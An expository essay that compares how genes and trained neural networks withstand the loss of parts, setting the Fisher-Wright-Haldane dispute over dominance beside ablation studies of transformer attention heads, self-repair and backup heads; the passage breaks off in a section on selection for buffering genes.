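# Is robustness to the loss of a part selected for or a byproduct? Genes and trained neural networks compared

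## The question, and three possible origins of robustness

In biology, a feature of an organism is robust if it stays constant despite a disturbance, which may come from outside, like a heat wave, or from inside, like a mutation. Computer scientists use the word in much the same sense for trained neural networks. Losing a part is one of the harshest disturbances in either field, yet surprisingly many systems survive it with little visible harm. Biologists have argued for about a century over where that ability comes from, and researchers who study trained networks now have a similar fact to explain.

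Yeast is the usual biological example. A geneticist can remove a gene's function entirely (a knockout, or null mutation) and measure how well the cells grow. In a single-celled organism, growth is a fair stand-in for fitness, the ability to survive and reproduce. In their review *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (2003), de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues wrote that up to 50% of yeast null mutations hardly affect fitness. They explained that other genes compensate for the missing one under the growth conditions of the experiment. They also warned that a knockout with a small effect in the laboratory may have a large one in the wild.

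The network example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads, each of which moves information from some words of a text to others. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off the 96 heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, one at a time. Removing a head changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and in four of those eight the score rose. In BERT, an early language model, they could cut any one of the twelve layers down to its single best head without a statistically significant drop in accuracy.

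This tolerance has limits. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), deleting the one head the method had singled out for a task left the score at 72.5 on one test and cut it from 100 to 18.2 on another. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a head whose removal cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.4% to 2.6%. The paper calls this result preliminary and draws no conclusion from it, partly because removing a randomly picked head from a second model lowered accuracy by 45 points. The number of missing parts matters too. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a few heads could raise accuracy, while zeroing somewhere between 100 and 400 made it collapse. An explanation of robustness therefore has to cover a common pattern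 with some dramatic exceptions.

### Selected for, or along for the ride

A yeast cell that survives a broken gene is better off than one that dies, but this doesn't show that the robustness exists because it is useful. Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it (Sober 2010, *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Any process that spreads hearts through a population spreads both traits, so there is selection of both. But only the pumping caused animals to survive and reproduce better, so there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. The distinction is causal, and Sober points out that experiments can test for it. Where two genes always occur together, a geneticist can knock out the first, then the second, then both, and see which loss harms the organism.

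Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, complained that biologists kept confusing a structure's current use with the reason it arose, and then settled for the first adaptive story that sounded plausible. Their example was spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces that are unavoidable wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics of evangelists and biblical rivers, which fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect put the spaces there for the mosaics.

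Redundancy, meaning that two or more parts can do the same job, is easily mistaken for evidence that robustness was selected for. Copying errors sometimes leave a genome with two versions of one gene, and Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation*, note that such duplicates often do the same job when they first arise. Each can then cover for the other. This protection exists from the start, whatever later keeps both copies in the genome, so its presence doesn't show whether it was selected for. The same is true of a backup, which is a part that contributes little while another part works and more once that part is gone. A backup looks like a designed spare, but it could have some other job and help out by accident.

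### Three origins and the quarrel over dominance

De Visser and colleagues sort theories of genetic robustness into adaptive, congruent and intrinsic ones. They observe that these match the positions of R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, the founders of population genetics, in a dispute about dominance that began in the late 1920s. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the copies can be different versions, or alleles. An individual with two different alleles is a heterozygote. Very often a heterozygote with one normal ("wild-type") allele and one broken allele does about as well as an individual with two normal ones. Geneticists call the normal allele dominant and the broken one recessive. Dominance of this kind is a form of robustness, because the organism has lost half its working copies of a gene with little effect.

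Fisher argued that natural selection had produced the masking directly. Most mutations in a well-adapted organism do harm, so selection should favor any change that softens their effects. He proposed modifier genes, located elsewhere in the genome, that spread because they hide the damage in heterozygotes. This is the adaptive origin, in which robustness exists because selection favored surviving this kind of loss. Wright replied that the selective advantage was too small. Harmful mutations at any one gene are rare, so a modifier for that gene has no effect in almost every individual that carries it, and its advantage is only about as large as the gene's mutation rate. *Dominance reversals and the maintenance of genetic variation for fitness* mentions "much personal acrimony" in their dispute.

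Haldane thought of dominance as a safety margin. If an enzyme works poorly under occasional unusual conditions, selection will favour an allele that makes more of it than ordinary conditions require. A heterozygote with one broken copy makes less of the enzyme, but still enough for ordinary conditions. Robustness to mutation is then a byproduct of selection for tolerating bad conditions, which de Visser and colleagues call a congruent origin. They find this explanation attractive because the environment disturbs organisms much more than mutation does. By the usual estimates, the variation that new mutations add to a trait in one generation is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the variation that the environment causes.

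Wright's own explanation did not require any disturbance. Enzymes work in chains, and the output of a chain levels off as any one enzyme becomes more active, so near the plateau, halving one enzyme's activity reduces the output only slightly. Selection for high output puts the organism on the plateau, where the biochemistry makes it insensitive to such a loss. Wright had allowed that dominance could also evolve, but Henrik Kacser and James Burns argued in 1981 that it is an inevitable property of metabolic pathways and needs no evolutionary explanation. This is the intrinsic origin, in which robustness follows from how the system performs its function.

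When de Visser and colleagues call robustness "intrinsic", they allow that selection may well have shaped the function itself, but their explanation doesn't require selection for withstanding anything. Payne and Wagner define the three origins a little differently. Their second class covers byproducts of other adaptations generally, with robustness to the environment as one example, and their third covers results of biophysics or of non-adaptive evolution. Wright's enzymes could fall in the second class on their wording but belong in the third on the original one. Two biologists can therefore agree on every fact of a case and still classify it differently. The original wording has the advantage of relying on criteria one can investigate, namely whether a disturbance drove the process and whether it was the same kind of disturbance that the system now survives.

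The three origins can be compared on a map where each point is a possible version of a gene network. The working versions form a high plateau, and the broken ones lie below it. A mutation is a small step on this map, and it is more likely to carry an organism off the plateau from near the edge or from a narrow strip than from deep inside a wide region.

- If the plateau is mostly narrow, evolution will probably reach it at a narrow place. A later move to the wide regions then suggests selection for robustness, an adaptive origin.
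- If the plateau is wide everywhere, any organism that works at all is robust, and the origin is intrinsic.
- If heat or hunger shrinks the plateau from its edges, only organisms well inside it keep working. They will turn out to withstand mutations too, which makes the origin congruent.

Huber, Durvasula and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression drives the evolution of dominance*, tested the competing theories of dominance on two related wild plants, *Arabidopsis lyrata*, which breeds with other plants, and *Arabidopsis thaliana*, which mostly fertilises itself. If a mutation lowers fitness by *s* when both copies of a gene carry it, it lowers fitness by *hs* when only one does. The dominance coefficient *h* is 0 for a fully recessive mutation and 0.5 for one that does half its damage in a single copy. Wright's and Haldane's theories predict that more harmful mutations will have a lower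 *h*, but Fisher's does not. Selection acts mainly on *hs* in a plant that breeds with others and on *s* in one that fertilises itself, so comparing the two species made it possible to estimate *h* and *s* separately.

Huber and colleagues found the predicted slope. Mutations that reduced fitness by more than a tenth of a percent had an *h* below 0.025, which counts against Fisher's theory. But they also found recessive mutations in genes for structural proteins, which Wright's theory does not predict because these proteins are unlikely to take part in enzyme chains. They concluded that neither theory fits all the data and proposed another, in which dominance arises because genes are active at their optimal level.

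Fisher's modifiers do exist, though. *Evolution of self‐incompatibility in the Brassicaceae* describes the first empirical evidence for them, in the genes by which plants of the cabbage family reject their own pollen. Heterozygotes are common at those genes, so a modifier has an effect in many of the plants that carry it. Wright doubted Fisher's mechanism elsewhere because heterozygotes were too rare. I think the most useful lesson of the dispute for other cases is that an adaptive explanation depends on how often the loss actually happened.

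The origin of genetic robustness as a whole is still debated. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, leave open whether robustness to mutation evolved in its own right or is a side effect of complicated interactions among genes. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness*, a study of bacterial metabolism, suggests that a combination of origins is more likely than any single one.

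### The parts of a network and how training sets them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

In a transformer, every word or word fragment of the text has its own list of numbers, a vector, which the layers build up step by step. Each layer adds its output to this vector and leaves the rest in place. The running sum is the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it:

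- An attention head looks across the text. For each position it computes a set of weights αᵢ that add up to one, and its output is W_o Σ αᵢW_v xᵢ, a weighted sum of the vectors xᵢ at the positions it reads, with W_v and W_o as learned tables of parameters. The heads of a layer run in parallel.
- An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately.

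Most transformers also apply normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a component uses it and again before the final output. The network then turns the stream into a score for every possible next word. The addition matters for robustness because deleting a head removes one term from a long sum, and every later layer still receives the other terms.

Ablation is the network counterpart of a knockout. Researchers replace a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on some other input, and see how the answer changes. Michel and colleagues used zero, multiplying each head's output by either 1 or 0. The likeness is only partial, since a yeast strain without a gene grows up without it, whereas a network is ablated after training and gets no chance to relearn. Later components can still behave differently because their input has changed. Ahmad, Seth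 and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, warn that an ablation can therefore understate a component's importance. In the hydra effect, for example, a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed.

Training a neural network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent does this by repeating a small step, θ → θ − η∇L, where θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters the opposite way. In practice, each step uses a random sample of the training data.

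Explanations of robustness often use three further terms. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Overparameterization means having more parameters than the network needs to fit its training data, so several parts can do the same job. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by having features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being French.

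### The three origins in training

An adaptive origin requires that parts fail during training and that the loss function penalises the resulting errors. Dropout, for example, lowers the average of L(θ, m) over many random patterns *m* of switched-off units, which directly penalises a network that performs badly without one of its units. Training with missing neurons rewards robustness to missing neurons, but a further argument is needed to show that it also produces robustness to the removal of a whole attention layer. Similarly, De Visser and colleagues see no reason to think that one buffering mechanism protects organisms against every source of disturbance.

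With a congruent origin, robustness to losing a part is a byproduct of training against some other disturbance. For example, an engineer might add random noise to the neurons' outputs so that the network learns to spread a signal over several neurons, which might also reduce the effect of losing any one of them. The disturbance can also arise inside the network, because features that share neurons interfere with each other. A network that copes with this interference may end up with spare capacity. Haldane's safety margin is the same kind of explanation, applied to genes.

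If robustness is intrinsic, the task, the architecture or the learning rule produces it even when training uses only L(θ), the loss of the intact network. Several heads may come to use the same useful clue because nothing in training discourages the duplication, or the residual stream may limit the damage from most single deletions. The plateau here is the set of parameter settings with a low loss. If nearly all of that set tolerates missing parts, training will produce a tolerant network without any pressure toward tolerance.

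Some cases fit more than one category. The random choice of data makes each gradient step jitter a little, and this jitter might steer training toward tolerant settings. If it does, the origin could be called congruent, because the jitter is a disturbance, or intrinsic, because the jitter is part of the learning rule. Choosing a label matters less than identifying which ingredient would have to be removed for the robustness to disappear.

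### One network and no population

Fisher's modifiers spread because individuals that carry them leave more descendants than those that do not. The translation is weak here because gradient descent changes a single network, with no competing variants to select among.

How much this matters depends on what one means by "selection". Natural selection and gradient descent are more similar mathematically than they look. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Russell Lande's standard equation for the evolution of a trait is a form of gradient ascent, in which the population climbs toward higher average fitness. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compared gradient descent with a procedure that mutates a network at random and selects among the results. In a test with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging many independent runs of this procedure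 with small mutations gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. But the runs never compete with one another, so they do not make up the population that gradient descent lacks.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can work without one. In his account, it needs random variation, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for gains to build up. He illustrates this with a single combination lock that has 23 lettered wheels. At one guess per second, finding a given phrase by chance would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter is kept once found, it takes about ten minutes. Arthur counts gradient descent as another example, because parameters near an optimum receive small updates and so persist. He concedes that its variation is not purely random, since the gradient steers it, and compares this with selective breeding.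 *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes gradient descent as a selective force on patterns of weights.

Even if gradient descent counts as selection, it selects for lower loss. If no part was ever missing when the loss was computed, the ability to survive a missing part did nothing to lower it. In organisms, mutation breaks genes in every generation, so robustness could always in principle be an adaptation, and the dispute is over whether such weak pressure can produce it. In a network, the pressure can be far stronger or entirely absent. An engineer can set dropout to remove a tenth or half of the units at every step, a failure rate far higher than any gene's. Wright's objection to Fisher, that the pressure is too weak, then no longer applies. With dropout off and no other source of failing parts, the rate is zero. The engineer also knows whether parts failed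 during training, and can retrain the network under the other condition.

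## Measuring robustness and telling the three origins apart

Biologists have no equivalent of a neural network's training record, so they must infer the origin of a cell's robustness from how the cell behaves today. Researchers in both fields must measure robustness before they can explain it, and the measurement is easy to get wrong.

Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, define robustness as a comparison. A trait is robust if a given source of variation changes it significantly less in the organism's present state than in a set of alternative states. On this definition "yeast is robust" means little until someone fills in the details. A workable procedure has four steps:

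1. Name the part that goes missing, the kind of loss, the output to watch and the reference.
2. Measure how much the output changes.
3. Rule out false robustness, where a part looks dispensable although the system isn't coping with anything.
4. Compare what is left with the predictions of the adaptive, congruent and intrinsic origins.

### What to name before measuring

The choice of part matters because single parts can become more dispensable without the whole becoming more robust. Hermisson and Wagner point out that when more genes share control of a trait, a mutation in any one of them has less effect, yet the total effect of mutation on the trait can stay the same. Similarly, if a network spread one head's work over four heads, each of the four would look more dispensable than the original head, but the layer would be as important as before.

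A system may withstand one kind of loss and not another. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Santiago Elena and Richard Lenski put 12 random insertion mutations into two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, one that had adapted to a simple laboratory environment for 10,000 generations and its unevolved ancestor. The mutations did as much harm in the evolved strain as in the ancestor. The bacteria may not have become more robust, or they may have become robust only to the mutations they naturally met, which the insertions did not resemble.

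The choice of which output to measure needs the same care, because a strain can be robust in one output but not in another. A yeast strain can grow normally without a gene and still have a detectably different metabolism, according to *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*.

### Mutational variance and knockout fitness

Biologists measure genetic robustness in two main ways. The first uses the mutational variance, V_m, the variation in a trait caused by new mutations. If φ is the trait's value after a mutation and φ̄ is its mean, then V_m is the average of (φ − φ̄)² over the mutations that occur. De Visser and colleagues measure robustness as 1/V_m, assuming that the mutation rate does not differ between the states being compared. Hermisson and Wagner add that the variance is misleading when mutations mostly push the trait in one direction. If every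 mutation slowed growth by the same amount, the variance would be zero and the organism would look perfectly robust. The mean change or the mean squared change is a better measure in that case.

Measuring V_m takes a huge amount of work. Researchers keep many small populations for generations, so that mutations accumulate with little selection to remove them, and then measure how far the populations have diverged. De Visser and colleagues knew of such measurements only for wild-type populations, so there was nothing to compare them with.

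Knockout fitness, the second measure, is much easier to obtain. A consortium of yeast laboratories deleted every predicted gene, one at a time. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that about 5,000 of the deletions left a viable cell and about 1,000 genes were essential. A cell that survives a deletion may still grow poorly, so most studies also record the growth rate. A knockout survey tests one drastic mutation per gene, whereas V_m reflects the mutations that occur naturally, most of which are milder, so an organism could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

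### The missing ancestor

Neither number is enough to show that robustness evolved. That requires a comparison with the ancestor before evolution could make it robust, and for almost every organism that ancestor is gone. De Visser and colleagues consider this a general problem for studies that compare living organisms.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to compare different traits of the same organism. Stephen Stearns and coworkers found that DNA insertions in fruit flies had smaller effects on traits that mattered more to fitness, and they took this as evidence of robustness. David Houle replied that the difference might instead come from the number of genes affecting each trait, since random insertions hit a trait less often when fewer genes affect it.

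A computer can also generate a substitute for the reference networks that nature has not preserved. *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks* describes changing a metabolic network at random, one reaction at a time, and keeping only the versions that can still sustain life on a given food. This produces many networks that do the same job as the real one without sharing its history. If *E. coli* can spare no more reactions than these random networks can, selection for tolerance isn't needed to explain its tolerance. The comparison is only as reliable as the model of metabolism used to generate the networks.

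Laboratory evolution avoids the problem because microbiologists can freeze the ancestor and thaw it later for comparison. But de Visser and colleagues warn that such an experiment may be too short for strong robustness to evolve.

Neural networks are far more convenient here because an engineer can save a copy at any point in training. The untrained network is still a poor reference because it cannot do the task and so has no performance to lose. A better reference is a network that reaches the same accuracy but was trained without the suspected cause of robustness, such as dropout. Similarly, to test for an adaptive origin in biology, Hermisson and Wagner compare an organism with its mutational neighbors (the genotypes one mutation away), counting only those that have the same trait and are at least as fit.

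### Hidden variation

For decades the main evidence for genetic robustness came instead from experiments that revealed hidden genetic differences. Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to a heat shock, and about 40% of the adults had a gap in a wing vein that is normally unbroken. By breeding from flies with the gap, he eventually obtained flies that had it without a heat shock. The original flies must therefore have had genetic differences that did not show. Waddington concluded that normal development buffers the wing against genetic differences and that heat disrupts this buffering. Other researchers saw similar increases in variation in fly bristles and mouse whiskers, often after a major mutation instead of a heat shock.

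De Visser and colleagues object that these experiments cannot tell whether the disturbance makes *more* genes matter or just *different* ones. Suppose ten genes affect the wing in normal flies, and ten others affect it after a heat shock. Selection has long acted on the first ten and has removed most of their harmful variants. Variants in the second ten made no difference in normal flies, so they have accumulated. A heat shock then reveals a great deal of variation, although the number of genes in which a new mutation can affect the wing is the same as before. V_m has not changed, so the normal fly was no more robust than the heated one.

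Hermisson and Wagner's theoretical estimates suggest that this bias could account for all the effects seen in the classical experiments, provided that the genes interact in sufficiently varied ways. They identify one experiment that avoids the bias, in which Greg Gibson and Sharon van Helden studied the haltere, a small balancing organ behind a fly's wing, in inbred lines from different populations. The lines differed by chance or because selection favored different values in each place, so selection toward a single optimum had not removed the variation among normal flies. A major mutation did not increase the variation among these lines. De Visser and colleagues think that when flies lose the function of certain heat-shock proteins, more variants take effect, not just different ones. But Hermisson and Wagner concluded that the literature of the time held no convincing proof of adaptive genetic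 robustness.

### Genes that look dispensable because the laboratory is benign

Knockout surveys can also overstate robustness, because some genes are idle under the conditions tested. A cell living on glucose doesn't need the enzymes for digesting other sugars, so deleting the gene for one of them does no harm, even though nothing compensates for the loss.

*Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* traced the flow of carbon through yeast metabolism and found that growth on glucose did not require 45% of the known metabolic genes. Metabolic genes seemed dispensable mainly because their reactions were inactive. The study does not count this as robustness, because most of these genes matter only under other conditions. Among the genes that were in use, duplicates were the most important source of protection, and rerouting carbon through alternative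 pathways contributed about 25%.

Testing deletions under many conditions shows how many genes have some use. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions* cites a screen by Hillenmeyer and colleagues, who grew the yeast deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions and concluded that 97% of yeast genes were required for optimal growth in at least one. This does not mean that yeast is robust to the loss of only 3% of its genes, because "required for optimal growth" includes genes whose loss only slightly slows growth, and a gene that is indispensable in one condition may have a working backup in another. The figure does show that the number of harmless deletions in one laboratory medium cannot be taken as the number of genes with backups, since a harmless deletion is evidence of robustness only if the missing part would have been doing something under the test conditions.

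The same problem arises in language models, where a head may be useful only on certain kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a head's own contribution to the output tends to be significant on only a small share of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Such a head would look dispensable if its effect were averaged over ordinary text, so they took many of their measurements on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most.

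### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Networks allow a measurement that has no close equivalent in yeast. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an observer can read off what each component adds to the answer. Let *C*ᵢ be the output of component *i*. The score that the model gives to a possible next token is its logit, and for the correct token it is approximately

logit = *w* · (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ) + *b*,

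where the vector *w* is the direction in the stream that favors the correct token and *b* is a constant. The formula treats the final normalization as a fixed rescaling for the input at hand.

The **direct effect** of component *i* is its own term in this sum, *w* · *C*ᵢ. It leaves out anything the component does by passing information to later components. The **total effect** is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it respond, Δlogit = logit(ablated) − logit(intact). If later components took no notice, Δlogit would equal the change in the ablated component's own direct effect, ΔDE. Rushing and Nanda define **self-repair** as the difference between the two:

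self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head brings this effect close to zero, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

Removing a head can make later heads perform worse if they need information it supplies. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and recognize it by a negative self-repair value for a head whose direct effect was positive. When breakage and compensation happen together, the formula gives only the net result. A self-repair value of 0.3 could be 0.3 of compensation with no breakage, or 0.5 of compensation and 0.2 of breakage.

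A positive value does not prove that another part took over the job, either. Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones write. Suppose one component adds *x* to the correct logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net gain of 0.3*x*. Without the first component, the second has nothing to cancel, so the logit drops by only 0.3*x*. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7*x*, even though the second component only stopped subtracting and did not replace the first. The final normalization alone can also produce apparent repair by rescaling what remains in the stream.

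Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text, so it is not limited to one task. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. In some cases the network overcorrected, and the correct token scored higher without the head than with it. An average over many tokens, such as "70% repaired", hides most of this variation and would describe few individual cases.

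### Three ways to ablate

The size of the loss depends on which of the three replacements a researcher uses.

- **Zero ablation** inserts an arbitrary value. If a head always writes roughly the same thing, later parts may rely on it as a constant, and deleting it then disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the head's job. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results.
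- **Mean ablation** removes what varies across the reference inputs behind the average and keeps what stays constant.
- **Resample ablation** inserts a value that the component really produces on another input, but that value may carry information that is wrong for the sentence at hand.

In mean ablation, the choice of reference inputs determines what information is lost. Wang and colleagues studied sentences with two names, one of them repeated, and averaged activations over similar sentences with three unrelated names. A head that normally passes on a particular name then passes on something like "a name goes here". If they had averaged over sentences with a repeated name, the ablated heads could still have signaled that a name was repeated, which is half the solution to the task.

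All three methods can put the network into internal states that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of this, since training did not prepare the model for such states. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the overall size of the stream the most. A result is more trustworthy if it holds under several kinds of ablation.

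### Why single removals miss backups

Wang and colleagues' task shows how much testing parts one at a time can miss. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and measured the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the other name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

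Wang and colleagues traced the answer back to three "name-mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. These heads had the largest positive direct effects of any in the model. To check for copies they had missed, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the correct name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name-movers. They suggested that dropout during training had produced these backups, but that needs to be tested separately.

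Even before the ablation, four of the backup heads behaved much like name-movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and the last two favored the repeated name. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names while the model is intact. So these heads have functions in the intact model, and compensating for the lost name-movers may be incidental to those functions.

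Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and different prompts. Removing the three name-movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28, or 11%. The method and the starting value both differ, so this does not contradict the earlier 5%. They then compared what groups of heads cost when removed one at a time and together:

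| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses. For random groups of the same size, the losses roughly added up. The table also shows that removing either the name-movers or the backups does about the same small amount of damage, so knockouts alone would not reveal which group is the backup. The backup label comes from the direct effects in the intact model, where the name-movers contributed 2.52 and the eight backups together 0.57.

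Removing the name-movers raised the backups' contribution by 1.11, to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. Heads not listed as backups therefore compensated for at least as much of the loss as the listed ones did. These other heads include the ones that Wang and colleagues had found writing against the correct name, so some of the recovery may again come from those heads writing against it less strongly. Removing all eleven name-movers and backups still left about half of the original logit difference.

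### The co-ablation score

Gong and colleagues wanted a way to find backups without knowing them in advance. They use a small example to show why studying the intact model can't guarantee finding them. In the example, the output is *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*, where *q* is 1 while the primary part works and 0 once it has gone, and *a* is the activity of a possible backup. While *q* = 1, the output is 1 whatever *a* is, so ablating the backup or nudging it slightly has no effect, and it looks exactly like a part with no function. When *q* = 0, the output is *a*, so it depends entirely on the backup.

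Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests each head twice. The researcher first supplies a set *S* of primary heads, such as the three name-movers. For a candidate head *u*, the steps are:

1. Ablate *u* in the intact model and record the change in the logits of all possible next tokens, δ(*u*).
2. Ablate *S*, then ablate *u* as well, and record the *further* change that *u* causes, δ(*u* | *S*).
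3. Convert each change into a size, *E*, and subtract: score(*u*) = *E*[δ(*u* | *S*)] − *E*[δ(*u*)].

*E* is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability under the intact model and averaging over prompts. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the model's predictions, and it counts as zero. A head scores zero if it is useless, because both terms are zero, or if it matters equally in both conditions. Only heads that become more important once *S* is gone score high.

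On the name task, the new score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone gave 60%. The new score did at least as well with mean and resample ablation, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of zero as the replacement value. But when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage, the figure fell to roughly 40%, so the score does depend on removing the right heads.

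A high score shows that a head has become important, but not necessarily that it repairs anything. Gong and colleagues tested for repair by removing the name-movers while holding the backups' outputs at their earlier values, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been making up for part of the loss.

There is less evidence beyond this task, since GPT-2 small is the only model with a documented list of backups. The score agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, which covered four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Users must also specify the primary heads before they can apply the method.

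### Comparison with double knockouts

Geneticists have long used the same logic. Two overlapping pathways can hide each other's importance, because a cell that loses one still has the other. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* describes a "double hit" in which a deletion disables one pathway and a chemical disables the second. The cell grows poorly only when both are disabled. De Visser and colleagues call it buffering epistasis when several mutations together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

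For two genes A and B, the excess is damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B). The co-ablation score uses the same quantity. δ(*u* | *S*) is the change from removing *S* and *u* together minus the change from removing *S* alone, so δ(*u* | *S*) − δ(*u*) is the double-knockout excess with the whole set *S* in place of one gene. Removing *S* as a unit detects backups that respond only when several primary heads are missing, which pairwise tests could miss. It also requires fewer runs through the prompts. With 141 candidates and three name-movers, the score takes 283 runs after an initial run with the model intact, while testing each candidate with each name-mover takes 567.

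The findings are similar too. Removing random groups of heads had roughly additive effects, and de Visser and colleagues report no overall excess from combining mutations in a mold and in *E. coli*. Large excesses seem to come from particular parts that share a task. An analysis of yeast double mutants found that the genes that buffer a process are most often a few of the genes that carry it out.

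As with single knockouts, the comparison is limited because the yeast has had a chance to adjust to its losses and the network has not. In both fields, removing two parts shows that a backup exists but not why it exists.

### What each origin predicts

To separate the origins, one has to vary the history of the system as well as its parts.

**Rate of loss.** If robustness is adaptive, it should increase with how often parts fail. Wright's point about rare mutations applies to buffering genes in general. De Visser and colleagues add that the harm done by each mutation matters surprisingly little, because selection quickly removes the most harmful mutations and leaves fewer mutants to protect. A network trained with dropout has no population from which selection can remove failures, so both the rate and the severity of failures should matter. If robustness is congruent, it should instead increase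 with the rate or strength of the other disturbance, such as heat or noise.

The kinds of loss a system tolerates can help tell the three origins apart. Adaptive robustness should be strongest against the losses the system actually experienced, and the *E. coli* experiment can be read this way. Congruent robustness should extend to the loss of a part only if that loss has effects similar to those of the original disturbance. Intrinsic robustness depends on how the system works, so past damage should make no difference.

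De Visser and colleagues would regard a buffering mechanism that has no other function, or even has a disadvantage, as excellent evidence for an adaptive or congruent origin. Selection should have removed a disadvantageous mechanism unless some benefit offset the disadvantage. For a network, the disadvantage might be lower accuracy while all parts are working. The absence of a disadvantage proves little, since useful protection can have only a slight one.

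Robustness in a system that has never lost a part cannot be adaptive. Biologists cannot switch mutation off, so they compare high and low mutation rates instead. Engineers can train a network without dropout, but to separate congruent from intrinsic robustness they also have to remove the noise or other disturbance that may have caused the congruent kind. Even if the network trained without dropout is robust, one trained with dropout may have additional, adaptive robustness. The difference in robustness between the two networks measures this addition, provided that they perform equally well when intact.

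| Question | Adaptive | Congruent | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does robustness rise with the rate of loss? | Yes | No, it rises with the rate or strength of the other disturbance | No |
| Is it specific to the kind of loss experienced? | Usually, though it may extend to similar losses | No, it covers losses whose effects resemble the other disturbance | No, it depends on how the system works |
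| Does it carry a cost? | Possibly | Possibly | None beyond the cost of the function itself |
| Does it appear in systems never exposed to loss? | No | Yes, if they met the other disturbance | Yes, even without any disturbance |

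## Direct selection for robustness in living things

Wright argued against Fisher that mutations at any one gene are too rare for selection to favor hiding their effects. Whether this argument rules out adaptive robustness in general depends on population size and on how much of the genome a gene protects.

### How much a buffering gene is worth

A buffering gene reduces the harm done by mutations in other genes. De Visser and colleagues calculate its selective advantage as the harm it prevents minus the fitness lost by carrying it. In most situations this is roughly U − *c*, where U is the rate per generation at which harmful mutations occur in the genes it buffers and *c* is that loss of fitness.

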